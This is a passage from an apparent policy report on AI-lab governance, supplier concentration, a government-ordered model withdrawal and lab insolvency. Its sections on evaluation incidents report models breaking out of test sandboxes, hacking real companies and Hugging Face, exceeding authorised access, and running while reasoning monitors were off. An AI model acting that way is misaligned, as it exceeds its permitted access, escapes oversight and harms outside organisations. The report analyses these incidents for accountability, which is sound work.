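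The Trust also receives advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The trustees can't veto either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 denies them any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a model they thought dangerous that Friday, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected. If that failed, they could replace those directors and hope the new ones acted in time.

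| Body | Whom it chooses | What it can stop | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, until October 2025 | Its own successors and the chief executive | Anything the company did | Staff and investors could leave |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, since then | Every director of the new public benefit corporation | A sale or merger of material assets, or a change of mission | Almost all its members sit on both boards |
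| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody | The release of a model | Its members are part-time, with no known staff of their own |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most of Anthropic's directors and its own successors | Nothing directly | Founders and employees together can overrule it |

Some writers have extended the early-binding argument to a government-run AGI project. They want its founding rules to provide for escalation, optionality and an end state. Escalation rules would settle who must hear about a warning sign and who must then make a decision. Optionality would mean staying able to slow down, share control or stop, for instance by not signing contracts that make sense only if the project continues. The end-state plan would set out what happens to the system, and to the project's own powers, once the project succeeds. A government project would have no shareholders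 to resist such rules, but the state's interests would be present from the first day, and the authority best placed to enforce the rules would also be running the project. Nobody has tried this design.

### November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The company had two interim chief executives in the next three days. Nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to Fortune. Microsoft and venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

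Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the reasons for the dismissal remain in dispute. Fortune cites reports that safety concerns played a part. The law firm that later investigated for OpenAI found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and concluded that worries about product safety had not prompted the decision. It also found that the board had acted within its authority.

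So the board lost even though it had the legal power to do what it did. The structure's designers had kept investors and employees from voting on directors but had not considered what would happen if those people left. Employees held valuable shares, and a company that many valued at more than $80 billion would have been worth very little without its staff. These interests hardened, as expected under the early-binding argument, but the structure failed despite OpenAI having adopted its rules early.

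We can't conclude from one case that every board would lose such a fight. This board gave employees very little explanation and had apparently not arranged for a successor they would accept. Publishing its reasons on the first day might have kept more of the staff, but it might not have, since the shares would have been just as valuable.

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and TIME reports that he told them it could not. His answer was meant to reassure people who feared that independent directors might suddenly remove a chief executive, but it would worry anyone who hopes the Trust will act as a check. The answer is also less true now than it was then. The Trust controlled only a minority of board seats at the time, but it is now entitled to elect a majority, and a majority of a board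 can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive.

### October 2025: OpenAI renegotiates its structure

OpenAI said it needed far more capital than its founders had expected and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit received a stake now worth close to $200 billion.

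OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions. The nonprofit alone appoints the new corporation's directors and can remove them. It must approve in writing any change of mission and any sale or merger of material assets, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board.

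This was a revision, and at least its procedure was legitimate. Public officials with legal authority over charitable assets negotiated the terms and published them. Not For Private Gain still considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. But the rule on safety decisions is arguably stricter than anything at Anthropic, whose directors must weigh profit along with other considerations. OpenAI adopted that rule ten years after its founding, when it was valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, which counts against the view that companies have to be bound early. The attorneys general had something OpenAI wanted, and such leverage may matter more than a company's age.

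Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. The public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the company would have waited anyway.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test, and it's still unclear how the committee did. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation, but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, so it lists the rule on safety decisions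 as potentially broken. That seems a little strong, because a bad decision by engineers doesn't show that directors were thinking about profit. A simpler explanation is that the decision never reached anyone bound by the rule.

The committee would have trouble finding out about such decisions by itself. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them, although it had hired people to give away money. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and had not yet done so. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Employees can hardly be expected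 to take their concerns to the nonprofit when its own chair describes it that way.

The charter's promise to stop and assist survived the restructuring because the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep publishing the charter. OpenAI has never invoked the promise. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and its rivals are making similar progress, so the condition for invoking it could already be nearly met. OpenAI has given little indication of how it now regards the promise, and it has not described what help it would give, or to whom. The company reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would add public shareholders to the groups with something to lose if OpenAI kept the promise.

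### February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. Employees took this seriously. A longtime critic cited in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

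In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement calling the company unsafe cite that decision as one of their grounds, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that stopping would not have helped anyone. The revised policy kept a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic was leading the field and its leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

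The argument about rivals is serious, and many people who worry about AI accept it. But Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when it had competitors with more money. The main difference by 2026 was how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing. A pause in 2023 would have delayed a small company's next model, while one in 2026 would have threatened revenue that Anthropic needed for its computing bills.

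The revision was legitimate as a policy change because the company followed its own procedure, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. But the 2023 promise failed to bind the company, because the people with an interest in continuing could release themselves from it. If weakening it had required the Trust's consent, the trustees might still have agreed, but Anthropic would have had to convince people who owned no shares.

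A company can sometimes hold a position without a binding rule. In the same month, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, at considerable commercial risk, though no trustee or charter forced it to. That refusal depended on the people in charge at the time. Early binding is meant for when those people have been replaced or have changed their minds.

### October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

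On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

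Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that guards dangerous models has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it could give the same explanation if it wanted to silence critics. An independent overseer would be useful in a dispute like this. The Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security, and dismissing safety researchers might be such an action. But as of September OpenAI had not published how it interprets those words, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee had any right to review the decision.

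In this case the structure has neither clearly failed nor passed a test, but the dismissals could still weaken it. Part-time directors without staff depend on employees and outside evaluators to tell them about problems. If researchers conclude that they may be fired for speaking to an evaluator, the committee will hear less often about reasons to halt a release, even though it will still have the power to do so.

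### October 2026: Anthropic's founders take a controlling vote

The first draft of Anthropic's confidentially filed prospectus included no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500. A later draft added one. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change.

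According to the S-1, Anthropic issues a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, but no right to dividends or other money. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can't outvote the founders.

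Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that any four of the seven founders decide how the share votes. If no four agree, it generally votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Issuing new stock does not dilute it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and still have a say in the controlling vote. This matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent.

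Anthropic's stated reason for the Class F share is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The founders' argument has some merit. Without the Class F share, outside investors would have elected the remaining directors and decided most other votes, and some of those investors bought the stock only because it was rising. Sharing control among seven people is also less risky than giving it to one person, as many technology companies have done.

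Investors needed little persuading. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. A developer can evidently rearrange control very late, in the weeks before a share sale that valued it at about $2 trillion, if the change favours those already in charge, so the case for acting early is strongest for rules that limit the founders.

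The Trust keeps its right to choose most directors under the Class F share. But the S-1 also creates Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These have no economic rights and vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' votes to overrule the Trust. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it had already said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

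In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and employees defeated its independent board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees could similarly defeat its independent trustees, though by a vote, which is more orderly. Requiring the employees' agreement could protect the Trust as well as threaten it, because they may care more about safety than most shareholders do. However, many of them own stock that a long pause would make less valuable. The trustees could probably delay, but not prevent, a release that both the founders and the employees wanted.

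The Trust's majority has also been weaker than it sounds, because the S-1 promises it a majority of the *authorised* seats, including any that are empty. Vas Narasimhan became the Trust's fourth director in April 2026, but Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May. His seat was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. On this count, the Trust's directors outnumbered the rest for only a matter of weeks in the first nine months of 2026.

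The trustees could have filled that vacancy, and nobody outside the company is to blame for it. Their backgrounds may help to explain the lack of urgency. Lichtenberg lists the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may be very useful if Anthropic runs short of cash, but it's less clear which of the four would object to a badly designed safety test.

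As far as the public knows, the Trust has never removed a director or used its seats to stop anything, so its design is untested. The founders' share is a revision that the company put to its shareholders and disclosed on the cover of its prospectus. Outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the Trust until shortly before the listing. loops argued that a company with a public mission should have published it, along with a separate voting agreement that might constrain which directors the trustees choose.

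The Class F share has no fixed expiry date. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. Public shareholders would then decide ordinary votes, and the Trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. But at least five of the seven founders would have to leave first, which could take decades, and Anthropic expects to make its most dangerous decisions about AI well before then.

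## What happens when one lab or supplier drops out

Whoever controls a developer, its customers have to work out what they would do if its models suddenly became unavailable. British banks and insurers already face this question. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which found outside suppliers' AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm.

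A customer can also lose a service because of a company between it and the lab. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed for students and parents. By July the company that built it, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*.

Frontier AI labs share suppliers. TSMC makes advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a lab that switched from one company's chips to the other's would still depend on TSMC. Several labs sell their models through the same few cloud companies, and at least four have used the same firm to test whether their models can hack. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when many firms build on the same handful of models, no firm can see the shared dependence from its own position or remove it through its own controls.

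### When the backup fails too

Buying from a second lab helps only if that lab doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. If every outage has a shared cause, both are down 1% of the time, and the customer gains no uptime by paying for a second provider. Reality is presumably somewhere in between. If a tenth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause, both are down 0.1% of the time for that reason and roughly 0.9% × 0.9% of the time by coincidence, or about 0.108% in total.

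| Share of each provider's downtime that has a common cause | Two providers, both down | Three providers, all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes a year | 32 seconds a year |
| A tenth | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| All | 88 hours | 88 hours |

A third provider prevents nearly all the downtime caused by separate outages that happen to overlap, but none of the downtime caused by shared outages, so in the middle row it cuts downtime by only about 40 minutes a year. Finding out why providers fail is more useful than adding more of them.

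These sums also depend on the backup being able to take on the extra work. If a large lab went down at midday, its customers would turn to its rivals within minutes. The rivals might not have enough servers, in which case they would go down too.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using either model. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

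The government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Fable through its cloud. The researchers had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was checking its own product, but if its finding is right, the withdrawal did very little to restrict access to this capability.

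Some American organisations got Mythos back after the government approved them on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those channels. A company that had arranged to buy Fable through two clouds was still relying on one model.

Most users were therefore without Fable for a little under three weeks. The British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers had been studying it, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, as Euronews (2026) reported. Fable had been out for only three days, so these were presumably trials and not services that patients relied on. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. Losing a new model while its predecessor stays available is about the mildest version of this problem. Users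 would have found it much harder to cope if the order had covered every Claude model, or had come a year later when customers had rebuilt their software around Fable.

Marchandon reports in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens, for example, uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron. The article doesn't describe any of these companies losing a service in June, or show that any of them could have moved important work to another model at short notice. Renault listed DeepSeek among its suppliers but said it was not yet using it in a meaningful way, and a supplier like that isn't a proven backup until someone has tested the switch.

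*Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, advises companies to list every process that depends on one named model, build software that can send work to a different provider, and test the fallback before they need it. It identifies the problem as reliance on a single supplier, not American government oversight.

That diagnosis looked incomplete two weeks later, on 26 June, when OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the US government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acted at the administration's request and called the step voluntary and short-term. A customer hoping to replace Anthropic's best model with OpenAI's newest would have found both restricted, because officials in Washington were worried about the hacking abilities of both. Older OpenAI models remained on sale,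 so the customer would have lost quality more than access. But a customer who uses two American labs still depends on the decisions of one government.

Before June, few European executives had planned for a cut-off. Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that it was something "almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". Forrester also suggests looking at providers in other regions and running models locally. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model on a company's own servers. But Octave Klaba, who heads the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were unimpressive and only Chinese ones were left. A European company that wants a backup outside American control may therefore have to choose between a weaker model and a Chinese one.

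### Four labs and one testing contractor

In the summer of 2026, four labs disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Three of the labs named the same contractor, Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic identified Irregular as its partner in all three of its cases. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had notified it of an incident on 29 July. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement relayed by Willison.

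Google's vice-president Heather Adkins was less direct, referring only to a "training partner" in the statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Irregular's spokesperson made the connection, calling Google's case "the same issue", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

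Irregular was the common link in these cases, but not in every such incident that summer. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and the models went beyond what it had authorised.

It is less clear what the four labs' cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the trouble to one test scenario, in which an invented company name happened to match a real web address. That doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario and only one depended on a matching name. All three involved an internet connection that should not have been there, so that connection is the likelier common cause.

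Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May. Nobody noticed until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Four labs were each checking their own models, but they shared a blind spot because they all relied on one contractor to seal the test environment. The mistake was also hard to spot because, according to Irregular, such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

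The shared contractor, Irregular, did help with the repair. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and within days Irregular had alerted the other labs and stopped the affected tests. Four labs with four separate contractors would probably not have made the same mistake at the same time, but the warning might have reached them more slowly.

The episode also suggests what would happen if a tester dropped out altogether. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July while it investigated. A lab whose frontier safety policy calls for such tests would have to delay a release or go ahead knowing less. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run its simulations, so the schedule has little slack. A regulator looking for critical suppliers by size alone would miss Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, investors reportedly valued the company at $450 million in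 September 2025, a tiny fraction of what its customers are worth.

### What the rules ask of firms that depend on AI

British financial firms must plan for the loss of any supplier, including an AI lab. As Shelby explains, a firm must identify its important business services and set a limit on how much disruption to each is tolerable. It must then map everything each service depends on and show that it could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes similar duties, including resilience tests and controls on technology suppliers.

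A bank that uses a lab's model to screen payments for fraud might decide that its customers could tolerate four hours of disruption. After June 2026, the lab could plausibly withdraw the model on a Friday evening. If switching to another model would take two days because nobody has checked how well it detects fraud, the bank would exceed its limit. To stay within the limit, it would have to test the replacement in advance, or keep a simpler system or enough trained staff in reserve.

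Rules like these suit a sudden outage. Shelby thinks they are much worse at detecting what he calls silent degradation, where a model keeps answering promptly but its answers get worse. A lender's model might misjudge a new group of customers for months while every monitor shows the service running normally. Shelby wants firms to limit errors as well as downtime, which is sensible but harder, since someone has to keep checking whether the answers are right.

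A supplier can also change a model its customers already use. When Fable returned in July, it had a new safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies users when it reroutes a request, but a bank that had tested its software on Fable in June would have been using a somewhat different product in July.

Firm-by-firm planning doesn't address the failure of a supplier that everyone uses. In October 2025 a cloud outage affected numerous British financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The UK Treasury can now designate suppliers as critical third parties if their failure could threaten financial stability. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can demand information from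 these suppliers, assess their resilience and enforce rules. These powers cover only the services the financial system depends on, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

The Treasury designated five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. None of the nine companies designated so far was chosen for its work as a frontier AI developer. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee has since welcomed the first four designations and said that specific AI firms may also need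 to be designated.

Designating Anthropic would have given British regulators a better view of the June withdrawal, and perhaps earlier notice, but it would not have let them reverse an American order. When a foreign government orders a withdrawal, a bank's own tested fallback matters more than whether regulators have designated the supplier.

### Why more agents don't dilute a shared risk

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, try to describe the system-wide problem mathematically. They consider many AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money, running on the same underlying model. Banks normally rely on diversification, because one bad loan among thousands hardly matters if the others are sound. Nagaraj and Lee argue that diversification stops working when every agent has the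 same flaw.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a costly error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the bank sees about 100 a day, and even the worst 1 per cent of days average just under 130, so it can budget for them. If instead all the errors come from a flaw in the shared model that appears on one day in a hundred, the long-run average is still 100 a day, but all 10,000 agents fail on the same day. Adding agents makes the share of agents that make independent errors more predictable, but a shared flaw still affects every agent on the day it appears.

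Such uniformity also attracts attackers. If breaking a model takes the same effort however many agents run on it, each new agent gives attackers more to gain. Reducing dependence on a shared model is also a public good, like Mengesha's crisis plans, so Nagaraj and Lee expect firms to do too little of it.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that someone has to limit shared dependence on any single model beforehand. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning about the shared flaw would hold with different ones. Their claim about monitoring is weaker because it concerns irreversible harm, and they assume from the start that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. If a bank holds large payments for an hour, some of those actions become reversible, and monitoring could then help.

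### Would more labs be safer?

Having several independent labs would limit dependence on a single model. Customers could switch to another lab when one fails, and governments would find it easier to stop a dangerous one. If a single company supplied every bank and hospital, closing it would do so much damage that officials might hesitate to do it even with good reason. Labs also learn from one another's mistakes, as Anthropic did in July.

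Having more labs makes service more reliable but increases the risk that a dangerous model is stolen. A bank with access to five labs loses service only when all five are down, while a thief needs only one of the five to have weak security. If, to use an invented figure, each lab has a 2 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year across five independent labs is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent.

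More labs probably also means more racing. A lab that delays a model has more rivals to lose customers to, and more companies have to agree before any of them can slow down safely. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it gave up its promise to pause alone. Merging the American labs would not end the race. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins!", and a single national champion would still face competitive pressure from China. Nobody has measured how much each additional lab adds to the racing.

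The benefit of another lab is also smaller than simple arithmetic suggests. A new American developer would probably use chips from the same factories, sell through the same cloud providers and answer to the same government as existing ones. Many of the failures that matter most would therefore disable it along with the others, and its model weights would be one more set to guard.

Customers can keep ordinary services running without a second frontier lab. In June an older model was enough for many purposes, and Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 to handle requests that Fable blocks. A payment system needs a replacement that is good enough, tested, and unlikely to fail at the same time as the original. Several existing models could fill that role, so there is little reason to create more frontier developers just as backups. Open-weight models make good backups because nobody can withdraw them, but that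 also makes them a bad choice once they are capable enough to be dangerous.

Duplicating the labs' suppliers seems to offer a better trade-off than duplicating the labs themselves, leaving aside whether a backup makes people less careful. A second testing contractor would not add to the race to build more powerful models. But it would be another company running unreleased models with their safeguards lowered, and it would have to isolate its test environments better than Irregular did.

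## What bankruptcy would do with a failed AI developer

If a lab ran out of money, its customers could switch to whatever fallback they had tested. A bankruptcy judge and the lab's lenders would largely decide what happened to its model weights, security staff and safety promises.

### How close the labs are to insolvency

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is about to run out of cash. Anthropic has about $237 billion before fees, counting its September cash and the money it raised in November (Anthropic, 2026). Its computing and infrastructure commitments have risen to about $901 billion, of which about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). Anthropic could therefore pay about half of what falls due by then with money it already has.

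Anthropic may also not have to spend the full amount. About $214 billion of the commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from March, but it has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity.

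Old forecasts of Anthropic's losses are unreliable. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) projected that the company would break even in two years. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, well above the $559 million projected in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. It then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed mainly $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

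OpenAI's forecasts have moved the other way. It now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of $25 billion, although its revenue is ahead of plan. It still had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). It forecasts burning another $40 billion in 2027, assuming revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending went as planned, OpenAI would burn about $75 billion and have little left by the end of that year. Borrowing would be expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, as Dina notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

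A lab would most likely become insolvent because its customers left while its computing bills stayed. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage with little or no notice, and five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue. Business Today cites a broker's estimate that Anthropic needs $1.20 to $1.25 of revenue for each dollar of computing to break even. It earned $1.72 in the third quarter, so its revenue could fall by more than 25% against the same computing bill before it stopped breaking even. Insolvency at either company looks unlikely in the next year, but the risk by 2028 depends on growth that nobody can forecast with much confidence.

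### Who else would lose money

In late 2025 the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* that a crisis at OpenAI would freeze all the interlocking deals around it. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, said that other technology companies buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, so OpenAI's fall would reduce their orders. He added that chips are also collateral for billions of dollars of loans, and if demand for chips drops, the collateral loses value just as borrowers start to default.

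A later Anthropic deal lends this some support. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion in the worst case, which would come when everyone is selling used chips at once.

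A developer's trouble can also start with its suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that some of its computing providers depend on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all if they could not get it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

Still, one lab's failure might not cause a general crisis, because rivals could take over its customers and chips. Altman expects roughly that. In November 2025, after a remark by OpenAI's finance chief about a government "backstop" caused an uproar, he wrote that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail, and the economy would be fine. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that month that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would take a failed one's place.

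Sacks's statement is not a law, and a later official facing a falling stock market could abandon it. His reasoning also covers only the supply of AI services. If one of five companies failed, the other four could keep supplying those services, but a thief could still copy the failed company's weights.

### The first weeks of a Chapter 11 case

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company keeps operating while a judge supervises its reorganisation or sale. The existing managers usually stay in charge but must run the company for the benefit of its creditors. If the reorganisation or sale fails, the judge can convert the case to Chapter 7, in which a trustee, often a lawyer, closes the business and sells what is left. A bankrupt AI developer would probably have to improvise, without the kind of resolution plan that banks write for their own failure.

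Courts have almost no experience applying these rules to AI. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) mentions one recent Delaware case, Builder.ai, which mostly concerned alleged fraud and settled very little about AI assets.

Safety staff have no special status in bankruptcy. Judges routinely let companies keep paying wages, but employees can leave, and their shares are probably worthless by then. The code also makes it hard to pay insiders to stay. Insiders include senior officers, who might include the head of security. The judge can approve a retention bonus for an insider only if, among other conditions, the person has a genuine competing offer and the business can't survive without them.

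A bankrupt company's cash usually belongs, in effect, to its secured lenders, who have first claim on particular assets if the company doesn't pay. The law requires managers to get the lenders' consent or the judge's permission before spending it, and lenders normally consent only to a detailed budget. For the safety team, that budget probably matters more than anything else in the case, because it determines whether anyone is still paid to watch the servers at night.

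If Anthropic went bankrupt, its Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably keep the right to choose directors at first. But a reorganisation that doesn't repay creditors in full normally cancels the old shares, and the Trust's power depends on one of those shares.

### What the company owns

When the company files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it has an interest in becomes part of the estate, the pool of property used to pay creditors. Morgan Lewis thinks it will be hard to determine what an AI company's estate includes, because the company's own code and data are mixed with licensed material. The developer's weights are almost certainly part of the estate, even though they are stored on a cloud company's servers, because storing a customer's files doesn't give the cloud company title to them.

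Lawyers consider it unsettled whether a model's weights can still be used if a publisher withdraws its licence for data the model learned from. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) reports that no court has decided whether such a model is transformed enough from the data to be used without the licence.

Spencer Fane also advises trustees that old chat messages, code repositories and emails may be worth a lot, because AI companies want them as training data. At a frontier developer, those archives would include records of how testers got past a model's safeguards and what dangerous things it did afterwards. A trustee who sold the archive in bulk could show the buyer how to misuse the company's models. The firm's lawyers worry about such a sale including privileged letters and trade secrets, and a review for those before the sale could also catch the testing records.

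### The pause on claims

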